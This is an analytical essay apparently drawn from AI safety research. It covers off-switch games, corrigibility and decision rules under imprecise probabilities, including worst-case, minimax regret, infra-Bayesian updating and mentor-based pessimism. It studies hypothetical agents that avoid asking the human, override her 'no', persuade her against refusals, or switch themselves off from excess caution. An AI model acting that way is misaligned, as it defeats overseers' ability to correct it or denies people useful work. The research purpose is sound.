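Neth argues that AI agents might not value learning, and gives imprecise probabilities as one reason. But in the original off-switch game, imprecise probabilities alone don't make an agent refuse to ask. If Alice's answers are always correct, a "yes" leaves only outcomes of zero or more and a "no" leaves only negative ones. Rob then follows her answer even if he reasons from the worst case, so he has the same reason to ask as he would if her answer were binding. The same is true of any decision rule that never prefers an option that is worse in every case. An agent using such a rule avoids asking only if it thinks the answer might be wrong.

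Another of Neth's reasons applies even when Alice is infallible. Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, and so is approximating it, so a realistic agent should give some probability to getting it wrong. Suppose Rob thinks there is some chance that he will respond to a correct answer by doing the opposite of what it warrants. This affects his calculation exactly as an error by Alice would if he were bound by her answer, so the same limit applies, and he does better not to listen if the chance is above 1.2%.

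A referee suggested to Neth that designers could avoid building agents that are sensitive to risk or ambiguity. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to both and may want their AI agents to be too, so avoiding such agents would have a significant drawback.

### Committing to a plan

The worst-case agent in the first example is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it makes a plan and later prefers to depart from it. Before it asks the human, its best plan is to act no matter what she says, but after she has spoken, it would rather stop. The table shows the value of each possible plan.

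| Plan | If she is right 10% of the time | If she is right 90% of the time | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act whatever she says | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Follow her answer | −3 | 13 | −3 |
| Do the opposite | 13 | −3 | −3 |
| Stay off whatever she says | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent can commit to a plan before it hears the answer, it no longer has a reason to avoid asking. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proves a more general result for the worst-case rule, that free information never has negative value if the available plans include those that ignore it. Any option the agent had before is still available as a plan, with the same guaranteed value.

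Iskandar also shows that the guarantee fails without plans that ignore the signal. In his example, every plan that responds to the signal guarantees −0.5, while ignoring it guarantees 0. He writes about medical research, where analysts can always disregard an inconclusive study. An off switch is meant to remove that freedom by requiring the agent to abide by the human's answer.

Commitment therefore removes the agent's aversion to information without making it corrigible. In the example, the agent becomes willing to listen to the human but commits to disregarding the human's instructions, so it is no more obedient than the Bayesian Rob.

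Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that keeping to a plan can make an agent's choices depend on sunk costs. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A player can first pay 3 to receive 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't yellow, she learns this and then bets on red or black, again for 10.

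If she pays, her best plan is to bet on red. She then wins on red or yellow, which total exactly 80 balls, so the plan guarantees 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to bet on black, which guarantees 3.33. But once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, her position is the same in both cases except for the 3 she has already spent. If she keeps to her plan, she still bets on red if she paid and on black if she didn't.

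Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe a proposal by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff that makes an agent keep to its plan by changing how it updates. The agent discards the priors that would make it change its mind. In the off-switch example, an agent that had planned to act whatever happened would respond to a "no" from the human by discarding every model in which she is right more than 75% of the time, even though those are the models in which her refusal most deserves to be obeyed.

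Al-Najjar and Weinstein see no independent reason for a rational agent to distort its beliefs like this. The method seems poorly suited to an overseen agent, whatever its merits in economics, because the agent comes to trust the human less just for rejecting its plan.

### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider leave the updating rule alone and restrict the uncertainty set. Their condition, rectangularity, concerns a particular piece of information the agent will receive, such as a yes-or-no answer. Take the probabilities of the answers from one model in the set. Then take the beliefs that follow a "yes" from any model in the set, and those that follow a "no" from any other. The set is rectangular if every combination of this kind also belongs to it. (Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version takes the beliefs after every answer from a single model, which is enough for their urn but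 not for the off-switch example.)

The set in the off-switch example isn't rectangular, because it assumes that the human's "yes" and "no" are equally reliable. The least favourable model after a "yes" has r = 0.1 and the least favourable one after a "no" has r = 0.9, but no model in the set combines them. A designer can make the set rectangular by letting the two reliabilities vary separately. The agent's worst case before asking then agrees with its worst cases afterwards:

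| Range for each reliability | Acting unasked, original set | Acting unasked, rectangular set | Asking, then choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 10 | −6 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 10 | 8.2 | 13 |

With the middle range, the agent now asks, where before it acted without asking. With the widest range, it no longer prefers to act at all, so it rates asking and switching off equally. Unlike advance commitment, this remedy makes the agent more willing to accept correction.

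It does so by discarding the agent's knowledge that the action is good exactly half the time. The rectangular set for the middle range allows any probability from 30% to 70%, and the set for the widest range allows any from 10% to 90%. If the agent was right about the 50%, it gives up an action worth 10 on average in the first row of the table.

The designer also has to know in advance what the agent will learn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the set of priors for their urn is rectangular if the player will learn whether the ball is black, but not if she will learn whether it is yellow. In the second case, combining two of the priors gives black a probability of one ninth, although everyone knows that a third of the balls are black. They object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't deal only with information that fits it. This is also a practical problem for an overseen agent, because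 people give answers the designer didn't anticipate.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. It uses a worst-case rule over sets of models but keeps the agent's choices consistent over time without requiring the sets to be rectangular.

Each model comes with an extra number, b, which records what the agent would have earned on the branches that didn't happen. When an answer arrives, the update works as follows:

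1. For each model, keep the probabilities of the outcomes that are consistent with the answer, without yet scaling them up.
2. Add to b the expected value, under that model, of what the agent would have done after the other answers.
3. Rank each remaining option by the lowest total of its own expected value and b. (The full rule then rescales these totals, which doesn't change their order.)

Suppose the agent in the first example planned to act after a "yes" but hears a "no". If the human is right 90% of the time, acting now contributes −3 and acting after a "yes" would have contributed 13, for a total of 10. If she is right 10% of the time, the two numbers swap and the total is still 10. Stopping contributes 0 instead, which leaves totals of 13 and −3. The lowest total is 10 for acting and −3 for stopping, so the agent acts.

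The agent has no reason to avoid the question, since it will carry out the plan it would have chosen beforehand, but that plan is to act even if she says no. With reliabilities between 0.9 and 0.99, the same rule gives 10 for acting after a "no" and at least 13 for stopping, so the agent obeys. The update makes the agent consistent, but its obedience still depends on the uncertainty set.

The drawback is that the agent's response to a "no" depends on what a "yes" would have led to. Suppose that after a "yes" the human would have done the job herself, for a payoff that doesn't depend on how reliable her answers are. Then b is the same for every model, and the worst case for acting after a "no" is 3 below the worst case for stopping. The agent now obeys a refusal that it would otherwise have overridden, although neither the refusal nor her reliability has changed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's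 complaint about sunk costs is about this kind of dependence, and it applies here too.

### Whether refusing information is irrational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that anyone who avoids free information should be embarrassed and should reconsider the preferences that led them to avoid it. They accept that commitment can be sensible in other settings. A player may limit her own options to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away his cigarettes because he can't reason away the craving. They think ambiguity is different because an agent constructs its own model of the world and can change that model if it finds it inadequate.

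Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the apparent aversion to information is a trade-off between information and commitment. Information is valuable even under ambiguity, but so is commitment, and in these examples the agent can commit to a plan only by giving up information. In the first example, the agent turns down the answer because it would abandon a plan worth 10 if it heard the answer.

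He argues more generally that a theory of ambiguity can fully keep only two of three things:

- It can allow every attitude to ambiguity.
- It can satisfy consequentialism, which means that a choice depends only on what can still happen.
- It can satisfy dynamic consistency, which means that the agent still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes.

An agent that foresees its own change of mind and refuses to ask gives up dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, as does the infra-Bayesian update. Epstein and Schneider keep consequentialism but restrict the other two. Siniscalchi considers each choice coherent and thinks Al-Najjar and Weinstein are only expressing their own preferences among them, though he shares some of their misgivings about giving up consequentialism.

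Like them, he rejects a naive agent, one that doesn't foresee its change of mind. In one of their examples, such an agent ends up with less than it could have had, whichever ball is drawn from the urn. In the off-switch example, a naive agent would see no harm in asking and would then stop after either answer. It would be a poor assistant, but it would never override a "no".

Siniscalchi's reply seems right as a defence of the agent's rationality, but it doesn't help the person at the switch. An agent with a reason to prevent her from answering isn't more corrigible just because the reason is coherent.

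Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature has failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He would keep the set of priors but drop the rule that ranks every option by its worst case. He starts from an approach in which one option is better than another only if its expected utility is higher under every prior in the set. Otherwise the two are not comparable, as with Thornley's preferential gaps. The agent updates each prior separately, which Nehring says avoids the dynamic inconsistency that comes with ambiguity aversion.

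In the off-switch example, before the human answers, acting is worth 10 under every model, so the agent prefers it to staying off. After a "no", acting is worth anything from −6 to 26, depending on the model, so the agent prefers neither acting nor stopping. It therefore has no settled preference against its earlier plan, but it has none for obeying the human either.

Nehring wants to fill such gaps with a separate theory of robust choice, under which the best option can depend on which others are available. A designer could instead use a simpler rule: the agent obeys whenever it has no preference. Unlike a rule for breaking exact ties, this one wouldn't be vulnerable to tiny errors, because the gap here is 32 units wide. After a "no", the agent would stop unless acting were better under every model in the set. In this example, it would act only if it were sure that the human is right less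 than 75% of the time.

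## How cautious each approach makes the agent

A rule that guards an agent against errors usually makes it give something up, even when there was no error to guard against. This conservatism comes in three forms:

- The agent asks more. It puts actions to the human that it could have carried out alone.
- The agent does less. It drops the action or switches itself off.
- The agent clings to its own plan. It bypasses the human because she might make a mistake.

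People who want a cautious AI usually mean the first form of caution, and sometimes the second. But an agent that books a hotel without asking Alice, because she might wrongly refuse, is also guarding against an error, and this makes it less corrigible.

The three actions differ a lot in how much value they lose. If Neth's confident Rob has the right prior and Alice never errs, asking loses nothing, booking unasked loses 0.5, and switching off loses 40.5. If Russell's doubtful prior is right instead, booking unasked loses 8.

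### Four rules and one hotel

Suppose Rob knows only that Alice's error rate ε lies between 0 and an upper limit. Asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking is worth 40. If Rob plans for the worst case, he assumes ε equals the limit, so he stops asking once the limit passes 1.2%.

Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, credit to the statistician Leonard Savage. The regret of an option under a given model is the amount by which it falls short of the best option under that model. The agent finds the largest regret each option could have and picks the option for which this is smallest. For Rob, with an upper limit of ē, it works like this:

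1. If Alice never errs, asking is best, and booking has a regret of 0.5.
2. If she errs at a rate of ē and ē is above 1.2%, booking is best, and asking has a regret of 41ē − 0.5.
3. Rob asks as long as 41ē − 0.5 is less than 0.5, which means that ē is below 1/41, or 2.4%.

A Bayesian Rob who considers every error rate up to the limit equally likely uses the average, ē/2, so he also stops at 2.4%. The two rules agree because Δ changes linearly with ε, and under both, Rob judges Alice by the middle of the range.

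An agent that always defers, such as one with Nayebi's weights, never stops asking. If Alice's true error rate is 10% and Rob's prior is right, asking is worth 36.4, which is 3.6 less than booking. If the doubtful prior is right instead, asking is worth 15.4 and booking 10, so always deferring gains 5.4. At this error rate, a designer should prefer the agent that always defers only if the doubtful prior is more than 40% likely to be right.

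The prior matters more here than the choice of rule. Switching from the worst-case rule to minimax regret doubles the limit at which the confident Rob stops asking. Giving him the doubtful prior raises that limit about 25-fold, to 31%, even under the worst-case rule.

Minimax regret also allows a compromise if Rob can choose at random. He then minimises his largest regret by asking with a probability of 1.2%/ē whenever ē is above 1.2%. With a limit of 3%, he asks 41% of the time and his largest regret falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A slightly wrong limit only slightly changes how often he asks, whereas under the other rules it can change his behaviour abruptly. But he bypasses Alice the other 59% of the time, and Neth points out that even one failure to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

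Minimising the largest regret also means that an option Rob doesn't take can change his choice. With an error limit of 3% and no randomising, the largest regret is 0.5 for booking and 0.73 for asking, so Rob books. Suppose he can also offer Alice the full list of hotels, which is worth 41.5 if she never errs and falls steadily to 38 if she errs 3% of the time. The largest regret is now 1.5 for booking and 1 for asking, both when she never errs, and 2 for the list, when she errs 3% of the time. Rob therefore asks about his one hotel instead of booking it, even though he doesn't offer the list. A designer who tests such an agent with two options can't be sure what it will do with three.

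### When the agent does nothing

So far Rob has doubted only Alice. Suppose he also leaves a share η of his prior open, as with the contamination set, and the outcomes he has to allow for include losses as large as 100,000. The upper limit on ε is 3%. The worst-case rule then takes him through all three forms of caution as η grows:

1. While η is below about 0.00075%, he books without asking, because he worries more about Alice's mistakes than about his own.
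2. From there up to about 1.3%, he asks.
3. Above 1.3%, he switches himself off.

The last figure comes from the guaranteed value of asking, which is (1 − η) × 39.27 − η × 0.03 × 100,000. This reaches zero at η = 39.27/3,039.27, or 1.29%.

Rob ends up doing nothing only if he doubts both his prior and Alice's ability to catch disasters. If he were sure that she would catch every disaster, asking her would always be worth at least as much as switching off, however little he trusted his prior. If he expects her to miss many disasters, he switches himself off at a much lower η. With the error rates that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best approval prompt, he does so once η passes 0.14%, and with their ordinary prompt, once it passes 0.07%.

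The other rules allow more doubt before Rob switches off. Minimax regret also counts what Alice loses if Rob switches off when nothing was wrong, which roughly doubles the threshold. The Bayesian agent in this table spreads the doubtful share evenly over all outcomes from −100,000 to 90, and treats every ε up to the limit as equally likely.

| Rule | Stops asking and books when the limit on ε passes | Switches itself off when η passes |
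|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Minimax regret | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Always defers | never | never |

The first column is for an agent that trusts its prior, and the second assumes ε is at most 3%. On this problem, the worst-case rule is the most conservative in both directions, since it is the quickest to bypass Alice and also to give up. Giving up would be silly for a hotel, but it may well be right for a plan that turns the sky orange.

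Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar paralysis when they trained agents against a worst case. Their agent is a mouse that has to reach the cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so ordinary training can produce a mouse that runs to that corner wherever the cheese is. To prevent this, the researchers let an adversary choose the mazes.

When the adversary chose the mazes where the mouse earned least, most of them were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Under most training settings, about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The resulting agents weren't competent in any kind of maze. An adversary that looks for the largest regret gains nothing from unsolvable mazes, because all policies do equally well in them. Mice trained against that adversary went for the cheese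 more reliably than those with ordinary training, though not always.

They also proved that an agent close to the minimax-regret optimum does nearly as well as possible on every mix of mazes it could later face. The proof requires a correct reward signal in the rare mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Designers of off-switch agents lack such a signal, so the result supports regret as an alternative to worst-case value more than it solves their problem.

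### Inflated uncertainty

A designer can make an agent ask more by making it less sure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in simulations that too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

Making Rob completely unsure can be more harmful to his usefulness when he has more actions to choose from. Suppose one hotel out of ten is worth 40 to Alice, the others are each worth −5, and she always answers Rob's proposals correctly. If Rob can pick out the right hotel 90% of the time, he gets her 36 on average by proposing it, and his Δ is 0.5. If his designer has made him completely unsure, he proposes a hotel at random, which raises his Δ to 4 but gets her only 4 on average. With two hotels instead of ten, proposing one at random would get her 20 on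 average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Rob can partly avoid this trade-off by applying the same contamination to every hotel. This subtracts the same amount from each hotel's value and shrinks the rest in proportion, so he has a stronger incentive to have his choice checked but still ranks the hotels as before.

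### The price of a question

The calculations above include no penalty for asking questions. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. There is one penalty for notifying the person, another for the person's answer, and a further penalty for each period that a task remains unfinished.

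One paper proves that no rule that ranks the waiting questions by looking at each task separately is optimal, because each question delays the others. Its method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In tests with three or four tasks, the method's costs were 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules for when to ask, and on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible.

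Agents that always ask can demand more time than a person has. If ten agents each have a two-minute question every ten minutes, one person would need twenty minutes to answer each ten minutes' worth of questions. Wang and colleagues assume that all answers are correct. If a person makes more mistakes when hurried, asking more raises ε, and agents that calculate whether to ask will start to act without asking her.

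Doubting the human doesn't have to lead to fewer questions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals, which has a reason to ask for confirmation because it allows for their mistakes. The same idea helps Rob. Suppose he asks once more whenever Alice says no, and cancels only if she says no twice. If her mistakes are independent, the consequences are:

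1. She wrongly stops a good hotel only if she errs twice in a row, which has a probability of ε².
2. She stops a bad hotel only if she is right twice in a row, which has a probability of (1 − ε)².
3. Asking therefore beats booking as long as 0.5(1 − ε)² is greater than 40.5ε².
4. This holds when (1 − ε)/ε is above 9, so Rob asks up to an error rate of 10%.

One extra question after each refusal raises the threshold from 1.2% to 10%. At an error rate of 2%, Rob needs the extra question for only about 12% of his proposals.

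Letting Rob ask again makes Alice less safe, because he gets two chances to win approval for a bad plan. Her rate of false approvals nearly doubles, from 2% to just under 4%. The method also fails if her mistakes aren't independent. If she refuses a proposal because she misread it, she will probably misread it again. The designer should limit Rob to one repeat request, because asking a third and a fourth time would wear her down.

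### Handing decisions to a mentor

The worst-case Rob switches himself off because neither of his other options looks safe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give their agent a better fallback, which is a mentor who can choose the action. Their agent starts with a prior over possible worlds and updates it. At every step it does the following:

1. It lists its most probable models of the world until they cover a share β of its belief, for example 95%.
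2. It finds the plan with the highest worst-case reward over that list.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor looks better by more than a random amount, or if every plan has a worst case of zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls towards zero. It also proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that hasn't happened before, even if the designers don't know how to describe that event. The agent plans for the worst case among its most probable models of the world, and a higher β makes it consider more of them. For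 each such event, its prior includes a model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. The agent has seen no evidence against this model, so if β is high enough, it keeps considering the model and avoids the event.

If nobody has ever disabled the agent's off switch, disabling it is an event of this kind, so the agent would probably leave the switch alone even without a specific rule against disabling it.

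The protection needs extreme pessimism, however. The probability that the agent respects precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the prior weight of the doomed version relative to the true one. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.99999%. A long period in which the mentor makes every decision would raise w and make this easier. But the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent this pessimistic would also leave many beneficial firsts to the mentor.

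Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could compute this agent's beliefs in a realistic setting, and their performance results hold only in the limit. They also cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The design also relies completely on the mentor. The theorem does not rule out a disaster caused by the mentor, and such a disaster would then count as a precedent.

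In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a test of familiarity instead of pessimism. Their agent asks for help when its situation is not close enough to any in which the mentor has already shown it what to do. They prove that both the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some errors are irreparable. They believe this is the first such proof for an environment with infinitely many states and no resets.

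The bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is 3% for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. This is a worst-case bound, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting the agent with a stock of examples would improve it considerably. The proof also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, but recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

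### What later correction can repair

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, examines how badly an agent could do if it knows almost nothing about its true goal. He measures the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst results the agent could have achieved. A policy that loses a share r under one goal loses 1 − r under the opposite goal. If both goals are possible, the agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half, however cautious it is, unless it learns more about its goal.

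Correction limits the worst-case loss if the agent can undo its actions. Suppose people can give the agent the right policy after t steps, and the agent can always return to its starting point within k more. Turner proves that the worst-case loss is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this bound is about 10% if t + k is 10 steps and 63% if it is 100.

The bound disappears if the first step is irreversible. If an agent must go left or right at the start and can't turn back, either choice could lose everything under some possible goal. Turner concludes that minimising worst-case regret is too strict a standard for such environments. He also assumes that the agent never resists correction, so his bound measures the value of corrigibility but doesn't help achieve it.

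### Doubting oneself more than the human

Rob keeps to his plan when he doubts Alice's reliability and asks her when he doubts his own estimates. This suggests giving the agent a wide uncertainty set for its own estimates and a narrow one for the human's reliability. This design is an untested inference from the results above. Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers can build priors that inherently favour deferring, and this would be one way to try.

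With the 1% contamination reaching values as low as −1,000 and a 1% limit on Alice's error rate, Rob's incentive to defer, Δ, is about 10. If the limit should have been 3%, Δ is still 9. Similarly, in Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that tracked too many possible human concerns obeyed more.

Rob keeps asking Alice even if she is less reliable than the designer assumed. If her true error rate is 20% and his prior is right, he loses 7.7 per hotel compared with booking without asking.

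A worse problem is that Rob relies on Alice too much. Suppose the possible loss is 100,000. Rob thinks Alice would miss at most 1% of disasters, so he calculates that asking her guarantees about 29.7, and he proposes the plan. At the error rates that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best prompt, the true guarantee is about −208. An agent with a realistic view of people would have dropped the plan, but the narrow set makes Rob too confident in Alice to do so.

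The remedy is to limit the two kinds of mistake separately. False rejections make Rob bypass Alice, and false approvals make her a poor safeguard, so the set should be narrow for false rejections and wide for false approvals. If false rejections are at most 1% and false approvals at most 50%, a possible loss of 1,000 means that asking guarantees 34.4 and booking 29.6, so Rob asks. With a possible loss of 100,000, both guarantees are far below zero, so he drops the plan.

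If the designer sets the limit on false rejections to zero, Rob never prefers to book without asking Alice, whatever his prior, because false approvals alone can't make him bypass her. This only requires him to assume that a "no" from her is always right.

That assumption is false. Hossain et al. and Yan measured refusal rates from 5.9% to 14.2%, and at those rates Rob's users would lose between 2.4 and 5.8 per hotel in good bookings. Such caution also makes the agent easy to sabotage, because anyone who can forge a "no" can stop it, as happened to several models in Biyani et al.'s tests.

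Neth's more basic objection is that deliberately giving an agent a wrong model of human psychology is not a promising way to make it defer, since misspecified models themselves cause failures of deference. One reply is that the designer has to assume something about people because, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour alone. Another is that the agent could use the wrong model only when deciding whether to ask and obey, and an accurate one for everything else.

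Under the second reply, the limit would also have to cover how the agent presents its proposals. An agent that believes every refusal is right has no reason to talk Alice out of one. But if it plans its wording with the accurate model, it expects some refusals to be mistakes, so it has a reason to change her mind.

The harm from a wrong "no" depends largely on whether Alice can reverse it. If she refuses a good hotel today, she can usually book it tomorrow, so treating her refusal as final for now loses little. If a car obeys a mistaken order not to brake, the mistake can't be undone. Preventing the car from braking is not a safe outcome worth 0, so the case for always trusting a "no" is much weaker.
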